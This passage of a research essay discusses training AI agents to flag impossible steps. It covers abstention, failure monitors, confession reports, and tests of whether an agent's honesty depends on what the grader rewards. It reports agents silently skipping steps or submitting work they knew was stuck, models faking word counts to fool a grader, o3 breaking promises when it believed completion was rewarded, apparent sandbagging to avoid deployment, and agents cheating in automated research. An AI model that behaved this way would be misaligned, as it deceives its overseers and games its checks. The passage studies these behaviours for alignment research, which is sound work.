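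The losses in the fourth and fifth rows are serious. Qwen 4B lost about one correct answer for each wrong answer it avoided. The 7B model in *DeclineCraft* declined 401 answerable questions, and the version without this training had answered 52.4% of them correctly. Guan and colleagues did much better, so a heavy loss isn't inevitable, but their puzzles have answers that a program can check exactly. All six results come from questions or puzzles, so they don't show how much work a tool-using agent would leave undone.

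### Stopping a run from outside

When the harness in *BAGEN* stopped a run as soon as the model judged it impossible, it saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models were usually late to recognize that a run would fail. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

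In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) left the coding agent unchanged and trained a small separate model to predict failure from the agent's three most recent steps. On one benchmark, this monitor let 99% of GPT-5.6 Luna's successful runs finish but stopped only 5% of the failing ones. On a more expensive benchmark, it let only 72% of the successful runs finish. Such a monitor can save money, but it can't replace a flag from the agent because it doesn't identify which step was impossible.

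### Rewards for individual steps

A single score at the end of a long run gives the agent little information about which of its actions were good. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) rewards agents separately for asking good questions. Each coding or database task has three to five gaps that a simulated person can fill, such as a missing threshold or two conflicting requirements. Four leading models solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to ask for it.

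Agents can't see many of these gaps at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, Opus wrote that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B to ask about gaps in its tasks, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the run, the model also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, a useful question adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so asking raises the expected reward if the question has more than about a 15% chance of being useful. Although this is a generous reward for asking, the trained model's questions became more relevant and found more gaps.

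It also solved more tasks, and training on database work improved its questions in software work and vice versa. The tests used only 30 new tasks in each field. Asking a question also differs from flagging inability. The simulated person answers at once, which makes the step possible, but when an agent flags a rejected password, nobody may be available to replace it.

Rewards for individual steps could also encourage the agent to flag problems sooner. Suppose a warranted flag earns 0.4, minus 0.02 for each step of delay. An agent that reports a failed backup immediately earns 0.4. If it waits 11 steps until the final report, it earns 0.18, which is still more than the 0.1 it would expect from a silent skip at d = 0.6.

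### A separate reward for the report

A confession is a report in which a model states how well it followed its instructions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write confessions. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to list the instructions it should have followed, judge whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only this report, and the score never affects the reward for the answer.

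An agent trained this way could keep its reward for an undetected skip and also earn credit for admitting it, so it would have no reason to hide the skip. But it would still be rewarded for undetected skips, and OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Because this is a share of all cases, the share of violations the model failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be one in ten if the model misbehaved in 44% of cases, but half if it misbehaved in 8.8%.

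Most failures to confess happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised its mistake. Confessions are therefore unlikely to reveal omissions that the agent hasn't noticed. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that a model may answer questions honestly but not reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. A step table reduces this risk by including a question for each required step.

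Training made the biggest difference when the model had misbehaved. After training, it more often listed the misbehaviour as a broken instruction instead of saying that it was unsure. Results appeared to get worse on a test where a high score would prevent the model's deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say why.

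Some of the benefit may come from asking for a report rather than from the training. When Ghosh asked Claude models for a final report, they disclosed the special case in all 55 runs where they had used one. Without being asked, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of 52 runs.

The reward for the report also has to account for what the report leaves out. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims encourages a model to say less. They suggest checking that the grader scores an accurate report above two other reports of the same run: one that overstates the work and one that hedges so much that it hides real progress.

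OpenAI's confessions come after the answer, which is too late for a step such as the backup. The harness could prompt the agent for a short report before each action that is hard to reverse. In the software release, the agent would list the earlier steps that have no receipt just before it starts step 10.

### Flagging for the grader

The main objection to all this training is that it rewards what the grader sees. An agent could learn to flag an impossible step only when a grader would notice its omission. It would score as well in training as an agent that flags every impossible step, but in real work it would silently skip steps whenever it expected nobody to check.

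*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides evidence for this concern. The researchers took early and late versions of o3 from an OpenAI training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, then trained copies on invented documents. For some copies, the documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For others, the documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

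| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference changed the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions on average increasingly followed the grader's preference over the user's. When users' preferences conflicted with those of other authorities, the model's choices changed little over training.

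These experiments didn't involve flags, and models with safety training may behave differently. But the results suggest that an agent's honesty can depend on what it thinks the grader rewards. If so, penalising the skips a grader catches might only teach the agent which skips graders notice. However, the late version rarely broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so rewarding flags may work well wherever the agent expects a check.

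Barak and colleagues reply that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the reward for a confession. For example, a model may cheat on a hard task because it has a 10% chance of solving it properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. It may also have a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a false confession, but if a true confession is more than 50% likely to convince the grader, confessing truthfully earns more reward on average.

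OpenAI trained a model with a weak grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to write false word counts after its sentences, and the grader became worse at noticing broken instructions. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. This is good evidence that admitting a failure can be easier than denying it, but a grader can easily verify a wrong word count once the model admits it. If an agent skips a check and leaves no evidence, denying it may be as easy as admitting it.

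Another reply is that training against deception can generalise beyond the graders used to develop it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods against ten problems. One was deception, defined as stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows to be false. Each method had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train Gemma-2-2B, a small open model.

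The best method reduced deception on the benchmarks used in the search and on one that the agents never saw. It also worked in longer conversations and on a model 4.5 times as large, and it beat the ideas of experienced researchers, who had no chance to revise them. General ability stayed largely intact. Results from searching against a single benchmark didn't generalise, which is a good reason to train flagging on several kinds of obstacle.

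Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement survives extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they note that some failures may appear only in agentic work lasting days. The agents doing the research also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises the broader concern that automated research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Benchmarks limit this risk for deception that they can measure, but they offer less protection against silent skips that leave no evidence.

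### Check what the agent has learned

The first test should use obstacles that didn't appear in training. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) distinguishes infeasible tasks, which lack something required to complete them, from ambiguous tasks, whose requirements conflict or leave too much unspecified. It also describes traps, in which an input looks usable but contains a problem that becomes apparent only during the work. A developer who trains an agent by removing tools should test it on ambiguous tasks and traps.

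Removing tools is the easiest way to make many examples of tasks the agent can't complete. Cheng and colleagues removed tools only from tasks with a fixed and complete set of them, which limits the other ways an agent could find to do the task. The developer should compare warranted flags before and after training, as well as completed tasks and needless flags on the matched versions that the agent can complete.

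An agent trained on 20-step releases should next be tested on plans of 40 and 80 steps, with the same obstacle placed near the start in some runs and near the end in others. If the agent flags a rejected password at step 5 but not at step 75, the training hasn't carried over to long tasks.

The hardest test uses steps that the agent believes it can skip without anyone being able to tell. The developer could tell the agent that the monitoring service keeps no record of who has checked it, while the harness secretly keeps one. If the agent flags 80% of impossible steps when it expects a record and 60% when it doesn't, about 80 runs of each kind give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ghosh tried something similar by telling Sonnet that one of its command lines was unrecorded. None of the four remaining cheats used that command line, but with so few cases, the true share of cheats that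 would use it could still be about half.

A developer with enough resources could also adapt Højmark and colleagues' experiment to test flags. The developer would train one copy of the agent on documents saying that graders reward flags and users prefer finished tasks, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. If the first copy flags far more often than the second, the agent is flagging because it expects graders to reward it. All these tests need repeating after any further reinforcement learning, since rewarding only correct answers can quickly remove a model's willingness to abstain.
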